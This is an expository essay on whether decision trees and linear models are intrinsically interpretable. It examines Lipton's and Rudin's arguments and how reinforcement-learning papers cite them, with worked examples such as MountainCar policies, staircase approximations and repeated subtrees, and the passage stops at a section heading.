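# How interpretable are decision trees and linear models? The argument in machine learning and reinforcement learning

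## Decision trees, linear models and the claim about them

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a model, the rule a computer fits to data and uses to turn inputs into predictions or decisions. The field has no single agreed definition of interpretability, but researchers customarily rank decision trees first, linear models close behind, and neural networks last. Decision trees reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, and linear models add up weighted inputs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that trees are "often considered the most interpretable model class" in both machine learning and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. For machine learning, they cite "The Mythos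 of Model Interpretability", an essay in which Zachary Lipton denies that trees or linear models are interpretable in themselves.

Papers differ in how strongly they claim that trees are interpretable. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write that human-subject studies have "consistently" found trees more interpretable than neural networks, citing Lipton's essay and an article by Freitas subtitled "a position paper". Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, cite Lipton for the weaker claim that people can interpret trees "when limited in size". *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that a tree consists of queries about the input features themselves. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and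 Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, call the division into transparent trees and opaque deep networks a convention, and add that the distinction is not binary.

The ranking matters most where somebody has to check a decision before acting on it, and medicine is the standard example. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe what a doctor may lose without access to a system's reasoning: grounds for accepting its recommendation, the means to spot bias or a spurious shortcut behind it, and any rational way to settle a disagreement with it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues found their own neural network using one such shortcut, the word "portable" in x-ray images, which identifies the equipment and has no medical content. A hospital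 that insists on a decision tree to guard against such shortcuts relies on the ranking being right.

### Four kinds of model

One invented example illustrates all four. A clinic uses two numbers to decide whether to order a blood test. The first, x₁, is how many degrees the patient's temperature is above normal, and the second, x₂, is how many days the patient has been ill. One patient has x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 3.

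A decision tree starts at a root node, which compares one input with a threshold by checking whether xⱼ ≤ v. Depending on the result, the input follows a branch to another internal node, where the tree makes another comparison, or to a leaf, where it gives its output. Every input follows exactly one path, so the leaves divide the input space into boxes R₁, …, Rₘ, and the tree computes f(x) = cᵢ whenever x lies in Rᵢ, where cᵢ is the output at leaf i. The depth is the number of comparisons on the longest path. For the clinic, a tree might first check whether x₁ ≤ 1. If so, the clinic waits. If not, the tree checks whether x₂ ≤ 2, and the clinic waits if that is true and orders the blood test otherwise. This tree has depth 2 and three leaves. Neither condition holds for this patient, so the clinic orders the test.

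An oblique tree has the same shape, but each node tests whether a weighted sum of inputs is at most a threshold v, written w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ ≤ v. For example, suppose the clinic waits if 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 and orders the blood test otherwise. The patient's sum is 6, so the clinic orders the test.

A linear model outputs the weighted sum itself, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b, where b is a constant. To choose between two options, it compares the sum with zero. To choose among more, it computes one sum per option and takes the largest. With f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 5, the patient gets 1, which is above zero, so the clinic again orders the blood test. A one-node oblique tree and a two-option linear model are the same rule in different notation, so ranking one above the other is incoherent. Yet Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues begin their sentence about the most interpretable class with "(Oblique) Decision trees",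 and elsewhere in the same paper they cite user studies in which ordinary trees are easier to understand than models that involve equations, namely oblique trees, linear maps and neural networks.

A neural network stacks such sums in layers with a nonlinear function between them. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the small fully connected kind, each of the k units in a hidden layer might compute hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ·x is that unit's own weighted sum of the inputs. The output is then f(x) = u₁h₁ + … + uₖhₖ + c. For example, a network might have two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. The patient has h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 0.5 and the patient again gets a blood test. The arithmetic is hardly more difficult than before, but a weight no longer has a fixed meaning. In the linear model, one more day of illness adds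 1 to everybody's output, whereas in this network it adds 2 for this patient and nothing for somebody with one degree of fever and one day of illness.

### Policies, and a world of four cells

In reinforcement learning the model's output is an action, and the action affects which input comes next. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution T₀ over starting states. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π maps each state to an action, and the aim is a policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards,

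J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with aₜ = π(sₜ).

The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value function V(s) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. It satisfies V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, illustrate a tree policy with a two-by-two grid. The state is the agent's coordinates (x, y), each 0.5 or 1.5, and the actions are moves left, right, up and down. Every reward is 0 except for actions in the bottom right cell, the goal, which the agent never leaves once there. A tree with one test solves the problem by moving right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise.

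This policy takes the agent from the top left cell right and then down to the goal, and the other two cells are one move away. No policy gets there faster, so this one is optimal. If the agent collects a positive reward r at every step in the goal, the goal's value is r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), which is 100r at the paper's γ of 0.99. Its two neighbours have a value of 99r, and the top left cell 98.01r. A tree with no test cannot match this, because it always makes the same move and the agent needs two different moves to reach the goal from the top left. Kohler, Akrour and Preux call the one-test tree the most interpretable of the optimal trees, meaning the smallest and shallowest, but the learning algorithms they tried seldom found it.

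The example is an easy one for other models too. A linear policy that scores moving right at 1 − x, moving down at 0 and the remaining moves at −1 makes exactly the same choices. For a less trivial case, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With p for position and v for velocity, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

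- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 with the car at rest, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes the car right. If the car is rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores become 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes it left, which keeps its momentum. The six multiplications are easy to do, but it is much less obvious what the coefficient −30.830 means or why the policy as a whole should get the car up the hill.

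### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

A designer who wants people to understand a system can restrict it to a class of models that people can read, which makes it transparent by construction. Alternatively, the designer can keep an opaque model and explain its outputs after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. One example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Another is LIME, which makes small changes to one input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model, usually linear, to them.

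Engineers can train a decision tree to copy a neural network. If they then use the tree to choose actions, anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may misdescribe what the network does.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models. Her first argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that matches nearly all of the model's outputs may use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model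 of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that ignores race could produce the same pattern.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, which is that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, above all for structured data with meaningful features. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while the ability to interpret results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. She also reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. This second case is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because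 COMPAS is opaque due to secrecy. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests an interpretable model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a more relevant example from the history of credit scoring. Hoadley found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data, and that additive models, which sum one curve per input, eventually did better than the black boxes.

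Rudin offers a reason to expect such results. Finite data often admit many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple member. Probably is the operative word, and even where the simple model exists somebody still has to find it. For a logical model such as a tree, Rudin writes the search as a minimisation of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

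where size might be the number of leaves. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The problem is computationally hard in general, and the common tree-growing algorithms do not solve it. They add conditions greedily, one at a time, and might use 200 where 5 would do. So Rudin is a poor witness for the view that trees are interpretable as a class. What she defends is sparse models, and she counts random forests, which are collections of trees that vote, among the complex classifiers.

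The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is sometimes real. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists, though the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was limited. A second study it describes, set in real policy contexts, found no direct trade-off, but also that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. This last finding bears on how models are ranked by interpretability, which is a separate question from their accuracy.

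The main reply to Rudin is that post-hoc explanations are inexact but can still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that natural scientists often distort their models on purpose. Frictionless planes, for example, don't exist, but they help people understand mechanics. Hatherley and colleagues add experimental evidence. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps than with the system alone. They also report contrary findings, including cases where explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine. It is possible to measure how inexact an explanation is, but hard to do it well. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, try to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation alone and score the match on unseen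 data. They find that some widely used quality metrics give a deliberately damaged explanation a better score than the intact one.

This reply refutes the argument that an inexact explanation must be worthless. It does not address Rudin's other proposal, that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. An idealization is useful when a model is too complicated to understand, but the proposal applies only when people could use a model they understand instead. However, the proposal works only if people can tell which models are interpretable, and they tend to rely on the customary ranking to decide.

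### What the claim contains

The ranking conflates four things a person might be able to do with a model. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin and colleagues (2021) come close to listing them when they say that trees are verifiable and transparent in Lipton's three senses. They add that the tree must be small enough and its inputs must be interpretable.

Following a prediction means working out by hand what the model does with one input, which takes a single comparison in the grid world. Reading the components means knowing what each part stands for. In the grid world, "x ≤ 1" means that the agent is in the left column, but the same test on an unlabelled sensor would tell a reader nothing. Understanding the training means knowing how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether slightly different data would have produced a different tree. Proving properties means showing that something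 holds for every input, such as that the agent reaches the goal within two moves from any cell, which takes four short checks. Topin and colleagues classify verifiability as part of understanding the algorithm, but such a proof concerns the finished model, and someone could carry it out without knowing how the tree was produced.

A model's individual predictions can be easy to follow even when the whole model is hard to understand. Ringer and Tokic begin with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. In a balanced tree of that size, a person can follow any one prediction with ten comparisons, but would have to read 1,023 tests to take in the whole policy.

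## What Lipton's account says about trees and linear models

The distinction between following one prediction and understanding a whole tree goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which most of these papers cite. Lipton asked what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable and found that many of them never say. He wrote the essay for a workshop in 2016, revised it in 2017 and published a rewritten version in the magazine ACM Queue in 2018. He argued against the claim that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks because people can interpret them. He mentions decision trees in only a handful of sentences and never compares them with linear models, so the essay cannot be the source of a ranking that puts trees first and linear models second.

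### Why people want interpretable models

Lipton considers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers. Researchers usually score such a program by its accuracy on new examples, which requires only its predictions and the right answers. Anyone who also asks for an interpretable model must therefore care about something the score doesn't measure. Lipton spends most of the first half of the essay trying to work out what that is.

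The usual reason given for wanting interpretable models is trust, a term Lipton finds unclear. If trusting a model means being confident that it is accurate, a good test result is enough and interpretability serves no purpose. But a police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data, or for the over-policing that its own forecasts help to perpetuate. Trust might also mean being willing to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A model that fails only where people also fail would do no worse than they do.

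Some people want to learn about the world, as when a simple regression shows that smoking is associated with lung cancer and gives scientists a hypothesis to test. Others want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it might have treated them less aggressively, and the pattern would then have disappeared. A doctor may just want useful information, which a diagnosis model can provide by pointing to similar past cases without revealing how it works. In the 2018 version, Lipton adds fairness as an aim, because accuracy figures give little assurance that predictions of reoffending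 do not discriminate by race.

These aims call for different kinds of understanding. Catching the asthma problem requires seeing the effect of a single input. Deciding whether to hand over control requires knowing where the model fails, and testing may reveal that sooner than reading the model. Sometimes a readable model does not help at all. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. Yet, as Lipton notes in the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, people can improve their scores by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which may make the scores less predictive.

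### Simulatability

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works. The strictest kind he describes is simulatability, which means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. He restates this as being able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. In 2016 he wrote that few people would suggest a human could contemplate a thousand parameters at once, but that most people could simulate a linear model with 20. The limit lies somewhere in between, and any class of models that can grow past it includes some that nobody can simulate.

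This is Lipton's only argument for the essay's best-known claim, that neither linear models, rule-based systems nor decision trees are "intrinsically interpretable". The argument is sound, but the conclusion is narrower than it looks. The conclusion is about classes of models, so a particular small tree may still be easy to simulate. It also rests on simulatability alone. A tree with a thousand nodes could still have a clear meaning at every node, which Lipton treats as a separate kind of transparency.

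Lipton's two statements of simulatability are not equivalent, since Ringer and Tokic's largest trees may satisfy the second but hardly the first. In the 2018 version, Lipton observes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow large compared with the length of the path from root to leaf. He suggests dividing simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The two coincide in a linear model or an ordinary MLP, because every weight is used in every prediction. The distinction therefore mainly benefits trees, which can be far too large to contemplate while each prediction remains easy to follow.

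### Decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Trees and linear models both do well by this standard. He suggests that a node of a tree might correspond to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and that a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. But a model of any class may fail if its features are anonymous or heavily engineered. Lipton also warns that a weight in a linear model, such as the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk, can change sign when other features are added or removed. He does not ask whether the tests in a tree are any more stable.

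Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, researchers understand the shape of the error surface, which gives the model's error at every setting of its weights. Lipton says they can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not seen, which matters to anyone who has to retrain a model automatically. He saw no comparable guarantee that training a deep network would work on a new problem. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a forerunner of the essay, also says that optimization is better understood for linear models, but adds that demands for interpretability generally come from outside the core machine learning community, from stakeholders who encounter the models in practice. A convergence proof is of little use to such stakeholders, for example a doctor deciding whether to accept a model's recommendation.

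Lipton does not mention trees when he discusses algorithmic transparency. He could hardly have said much in their favour, since the usual tree-growing algorithms are greedy and, as Rudin points out, do not find the best small tree. Algorithmic transparency is the only kind of transparency on which he calls the superiority of linear models over deep networks uncontroversial, and it gives no reason to rank trees above linear models.

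Lipton's three notions of simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency are not nested, so a class of models can rank high on one and low on another. A three-leaf tree that tests unlabelled sensor readings is simulatable but not decomposable. A linear model with 10,000 clearly labelled inputs may have meaningful weights and a unique solution, but nobody can take it all in. A small tree may also come out of a training procedure that nobody understands, which is common in reinforcement learning. In 2016 Lipton described decomposability as "less strict" than simulatability, which wrongly suggests that every simulatable model is decomposable, that every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent, and that a tree moves from the strictest notion to the weakest as it grows. He dropped the phrase in 2018.

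### What Lipton concludes

Lipton's main conclusion is that linear models are not "strictly" more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on the notion of interpretability. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when those inputs are heavily engineered. Lipton considers deep networks better for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because they learn rich representations that people can visualize or use to group similar cases. He grants that linear models have the better track record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

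In the later versions he argues that choosing between linear and deep models often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, whereas linear models often need hand-engineered inputs to perform comparably. He cites his work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records with missing data, where linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, only by becoming less decomposable.

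This comparison between linear models and networks is the weakest step in the essay. Decomposability requires meaningful parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a network with meaningful inputs still has hidden units with no obvious meaning. Even if a linear model with engineered features fails this test, the network may fail it too. Lipton claims only that the network's features are meaningful "if nothing else".

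He also sets a rule for other authors: "To be meaningful, any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition." Authors who claim a form of transparency can show directly that their model has it. Authors who offer post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. He does not think transparency is always worth the trade-offs. He notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that some arguments against opaque models appear to rule out any system that could match human abilities on complex tasks.

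Reinforcement learning is outside the essay's scope. In 2016 Lipton wrote that broadening the discussion would be counterproductive, and referred readers to a study of how legible a robot's movements are to people. In 2018 he justified the limit by saying that supervised learning dominates real-world applications. He discusses reinforcement learning only as future work. He observes that an agent can learn the effects of its actions but may have to experiment in the world to do so, with real consequences, and that its designers must still express success as a single number.

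Papers on tree policies borrow Lipton's framework, which he had not applied to policies. Most of it transfers, because a policy also maps inputs to outputs. But to predict what an agent will do, a person must apply the policy many times in a row and also predict how the environment responds between steps. Kohler and colleagues note that operators might read a policy repeatedly until a task ends. Predicting the environment is a separate skill, and a person could fail at it even with a perfectly simulatable tree.

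### The 2016 and 2018 texts

Lipton reached the same conclusions in 2016 and 2018, but he changed how he compared trees with neural networks. In 2016 he wrote that models with too many inputs, rule lists that are too long and trees that are too deep "are no more interpretable than deep neural networks". In 2018 he wrote that they "could all be considered less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". The later wording is more tentative, but the claim is stronger because it ranks some trees below some networks. That comparison is between large trees and small networks, and he doesn't claim in either version that a network is easier to understand than a tree of the same size.

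Other changes are smaller. In the 2017 revision he qualified the sentence about intrinsic interpretability with "we suggest that", and in 2018 he removed the hedge. The 2018 version also omits the figures of 20 and a thousand parameters, and it widens the uncertainty about what counts as reasonable from "a couple" of orders of magnitude to "several". The workshop text does not divide simulatability into size and computation, so a paper that relies on that division has to cite a later version. The main conclusions are the same in all versions.

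### How later papers cite him

Vos and Verwer, in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, cite Lipton for two different claims. In their introduction they write, without qualification, that trees are popular because "they can be directly interpreted", which is the kind of claim Lipton wrote his essay to question. A page later they add the condition "when limited in size", which makes the claim a fair summary of his view on simulatability. They follow the qualified claim in practice, limiting their trees to 16 leaves and describing the trees from dtControl, a tool that converts controllers exactly into trees, as usually too large to interpret.

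Topin and colleagues are more careful still, writing in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that trees "conditionally exhibit" Lipton's three properties. Their conditions, small size and interpretable inputs, come from his definitions. However, their evidence for algorithmic transparency is that trees are verifiable, whereas Lipton, in the version they cite, applies the term to the "learning algorithm itself".

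The slip matters for Topin and colleagues' own method. They alter the task so that any policy the agent learns is equivalent to a decision tree, which lets them train a neural network on it. They present being able to use a "non-interpretable function approximator" during training as an advantage, and it may well help performance. But if nobody can guarantee how the network's training will turn out, the policy lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, however small the final tree is.

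Several papers cite Lipton for what other people believe. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) write that trees "are viewed as the de facto technique for interpretable and transparent ML", and cite him together with earlier work by Rudin. This may be an accurate report of opinion, but Lipton is an odd source for it, because the opinion he sets out to dispute is about linear models. He does mention in the 2018 version that Liu and colleagues regard regression trees, which predict numbers, as interpretable, but he reports in the same sentence that they regard Bayesian neural networks as interpretable too. Anyone who saw only the citation in Silva and colleagues would think he supported the customary view.

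Kohler and colleagues cite him in the same way for their remark that trees are often considered the most interpretable class. Elsewhere they cite him for the opposing point that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact MLP. The 2018 wording supports this second use. Kohler and colleagues also turn his two subtypes of simulatability into quantities a computer can measure. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action to represent the computation a person would have to reproduce, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it. Lipton did not propose these measurements, but they are a reasonable extension of his distinction.

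In a third citation in the same paper, Kohler and colleagues misstate Lipton's position. They name him, alongside Doshi-Velez and Kim, among those who argue that every belief about interpretability needs verification with user studies. Lipton does insist on a definition, but he also writes that authors can show transparency directly. Someone who defines simulatability as having at most 20 parameters can check whether a model qualifies by counting its parameters. A user study would help determine whether 20 is the right number, since that is a question about people, but Lipton does not call for one.

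Ringer and Tokic's citation of Lipton is the least accurate. They cite his essay for their claim that human-subject studies consistently favour trees, but it reports no experiment with human subjects. Its bibliography includes a relevant study by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) of how well people understand decision tables, trees and rules. But Lipton cites that study only as an example of research in which a model informs a human decision-maker, and he does not describe its findings. The only other source Ringer and Tokic cite for the claim is Freitas's position paper. They also call for user studies to find out which measures correlate with human understanding, which suggests the evidence is less settled than "consistently" implies.

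### Trees of ordinary size

A defender of the customary ranking can reply that Lipton's counterexample is a deep tree, that nobody recommends deep trees to people who want to understand a model, and that trees of the recommended sizes satisfy his criteria. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SPOT* that a tree of limited size is simulatable, because a person can follow the path by hand, and decomposable, because each node is an understandable rule. They take these terms from a survey by Glanois and colleagues and do not cite Lipton.

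Their example is a tiger that chases a randomly moving antelope on a five-by-five grid. Each state has four coordinates, two for each animal, which gives 5⁴ = 625 states. A tree of depth 3 chooses the tiger's move in all of them with eight rules. For instance, if the antelope is against the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger first closes the horizontal gap.

Lipton's rough figures from 2016 make it possible to check the defence. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, each with a feature and a threshold, and L outputs, so a reader has to take in

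2(L − 1) + L = 3L − 2

items. For the tiger's eight leaves that is 22, about the same as the 20-parameter linear model that he thought most people could simulate. Vos and Verwer's limit of 16 leaves gives 46. The trees of 1,024 leaves with which Ringer and Tokic begin have 3,070, far beyond the thousand that he thought few people would defend. Ringer and Tokic do not defend them either. They prune their trees because the originals are often too large for people to understand reliably, and for CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, they get down to six leaves, or 16 items, without losing performance. So the defence succeeds for simulatability, provided that a small tree can do the job.

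It is less secure for decomposability, even in the tiger example. Xiong and colleagues explain one pair of rules by saying that the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above. This explanation is intuitive, but the node performs a different calculation. It tests whether the tiger's vertical coordinate is at most 0.4, which does not involve the antelope's position. An ordinary tree cannot compare two coordinates in a single test, but an oblique tree or a linear model can, with the weights 1 and −1. Here the weighted sum would match the intuitive explanation better than the threshold does.

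The defence also works for models other than trees. The linear policy for MountainCar has nine parameters. In the clinic example, the tree has seven items by the same count, the linear model three and the two-unit network nine, and anyone who can multiply can work through all of them. If a tree is simulatable because it is small, then so is a small linear model or a small network, and simulatability gives no reason to rank trees as more interpretable. Decomposability does separate trees and linear models from networks when the inputs are meaningful, because the weights in a network have no fixed interpretation. But Lipton's criteria don't determine whether a small tree is more interpretable than a small linear model, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

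## Following a prediction by hand

Whether a small tree is easier to follow than a small linear model depends partly on how much arithmetic each one takes. A complete tree of depth d contains 2ᵈ − 1 tests, but a prediction takes only d comparisons, one for each test on the path from the root to a leaf. Each extra level adds one comparison to the prediction and roughly doubles the number of tests in the tree.

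A linear policy with p features and k actions takes pk multiplications, pk additions, and k − 1 comparisons to find the highest score. An oblique tree takes up to p multiplications at each node, or up to dp for a path of d nodes. An MLP with two hidden layers of h units takes h(p + h + k) multiplications, and the reader must also replace any negative sum in the hidden layers with zero.

LunarLander, a standard task of landing a spacecraft, has eight features and four actions. It is one of the tasks on which Kohler and colleagues compared policies. The table gives the counts for four models of modest size. The last column extends the earlier count of items to include weights and constants.

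| Model for LunarLander | Work for one action | Items in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 4 | 4 comparisons | 46 |
| Oblique tree of depth 4 | 32 multiplications, 4 comparisons | 151 |
| Linear policy | 32 multiplications, 3 comparisons | 36 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 8 units | 160 multiplications, 3 comparisons | 180 |

The ordinary tree is by far the quickest to follow, but the linear policy has fewer items to read. So the simpler model depends on which of Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability one uses, even at a size that people do recommend. Kohler and colleagues also list very small networks, from 2×2 to 16×16. If those figures mean two hidden layers with the given number of units, the smallest network takes 28 multiplications on LunarLander and has 36 parameters, so it is no more work than the linear policy. The largest takes 448 multiplications.

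The tree's advantage grows with the number of features and actions, because neither affects the length of a path. In Kohler and colleagues' version of the Atari game Seaquest, the agent receives 180 numbers and chooses among 18 actions. A linear policy takes up to 3,240 multiplications per move, whereas a tree of depth 4 still takes four comparisons, though a tree that small may not play the game well.

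### MountainCar with pencil and paper

The linear policy for MountainCar shows what the arithmetic is like. Suppose the car is at position −0.5 and is rolling right at 0.02. The three scores are:

- push left: −0.4845 − 0.6166 + 0.575 ≈ −0.53
- do nothing: 0.1025 + 0.4518 − 0.63 ≈ −0.08
- push right: 0.3815 + 0.1647 + 0.054 ≈ 0.60

The policy pushes the car right. Working this out by hand takes a minute or two, but following the car for a hundred steps would take 600 multiplications.

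For comparison, a tree with one test could push left if the velocity is at most 0 and right otherwise. This tree is invented and is not one of the policies that Kohler and colleagues trained. At a velocity of 0.02, it also pushes right, after a single comparison. It is easy to see why it might work, since a push in the direction of motion always adds energy. But with the car at rest at −0.5, the tree pushes left, while the linear policy pushes right.

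The comparison flatters the tree, because nobody has to read the linear policy in the form in which Kohler and colleagues print it. Subtracting the score for pushing left from the score for pushing right shows that right beats left whenever

v > 0.044p + 0.013.

To choose between pushing left and pushing right, the linear policy also compares the velocity with a threshold, but the threshold changes with position, from about −0.009 at p = −0.5 to 0.013 at p = 0. Doing nothing has the highest score only when the car is moving right at more than about 0.03. At p = −0.5, the car must be moving right at more than 0.067, close to the task's speed limit of 0.07. The policy therefore pushes roughly in the direction of motion and coasts when the car is already moving right fast enough.

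That description is about as easy to understand as the tree. But a person could work through the three scores for dozens of states without discovering it, so being able to step through a calculation does not guarantee understanding the policy.

### Slanted boundaries

A threshold that changes with position is hard to represent with an ordinary tree. The simplest case is a rule on the unit square that depends only on whether y is greater than x. A linear model or an oblique tree represents this rule exactly with one test, x − y ≤ 0. An ordinary tree can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

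Suppose the tree divides the square into m columns of width 1/m and, within each column, compares y with the height of the diagonal at the column's centre. Each column needs two leaves, one above the step and one below, which makes 2m leaves. Within a column, the diagonal and the step enclose two right-angled triangles whose legs have length 1/(2m). Their combined area is 1/(4m²), so the share of the square that the tree misclassifies is

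m × 1/(4m²) = 1/(4m).

With eight steps, the tree has 16 leaves, which is Vos and Verwer's limit, and its error is about 3%. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps and 50 leaves.

Someone following a single prediction would hardly notice the tree's size. The eight-step tree takes four comparisons, three to find the column and one to check y. A tree with 250 steps and 500 leaves has an error of 0.1% and still takes at most nine comparisons. Size only makes it difficult to read the whole tree, because the reader has to recognise 499 tests as one diagonal line.

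The tree needs more leaves to reach the same error when the rule has more inputs. If the rule is whether z exceeds the average of x and y, the same construction needs a grid of columns. A six-by-six grid gives an error of about 3%, as before, but takes 72 leaves, compared with 16 for the two-input rule.

When the inputs are whole numbers, the staircase can be exact, but it takes many leaves. In Xiong and colleagues' game on a five-by-five grid, it is natural to check whether the tiger is below the antelope. Any ordinary tree that checks this exactly needs at least nine leaves, one more than their whole policy has. The five cases where the animals are in the same row must go to five different leaves, because a leaf that contained two of them would also contain a case where the tiger is lower. By the same reasoning, the four cases where the tiger is exactly one row lower need four more leaves.

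Linear models have the opposite weakness, since no single weighted sum can reproduce a region with a corner. The clinic's first tree defines such a region by ordering a blood test only if the temperature is more than one degree above normal and the illness has lasted more than two days. The relative size of a tree and a linear model therefore depends on whether the task has slanted boundaries or corners, which a designer may not know in advance.

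### Repeated subtrees

Trees can also grow large because their branches never rejoin. Suppose the clinic orders a blood test for any patient who has both a fever and a cough, or both a rash and a history of recent travel. A tree might test for fever first and, if the patient has one, for a cough. Patients with both get the blood test. Everybody else needs checking for a rash and for travel, but these patients are on two different branches, one for fever without a cough and one for no fever. The tree must therefore contain the same rash-and-travel subtree twice, which gives it six tests for a rule with four conditions.

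Each further pair of conditions roughly doubles the tree. A tree built this way for n pairs has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 tests, so five pairs, or ten conditions, take 62 tests. Changing the order of the tests cannot help much. Patients who have exactly one condition from each pair come in 2ⁿ kinds, and none of them should get a blood test. Two kinds that shared a leaf would have different conditions in some pair, so the path to that leaf could not have tested either condition in that pair. A patient with both conditions could then reach the same leaf and would wrongly be sent home. Each kind therefore needs its own leaf, so every correct tree for five pairs has at least 32 leaves where the patient gets no blood test.

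A small neural network can compute this rule. Each input is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. For each pair of conditions, a hidden unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the five units and subtracts 0.5, which gives a positive number exactly when the clinic should order the test. It has 21 nonzero parameters, compared with 187 items in the tree with 62 tests.

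Lipton remarked that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree. He gave no example, but this network is one. But training is unlikely to produce a network this tidy, and following one patient through the tree still takes at most ten comparisons.

### Tests that a prediction does not need

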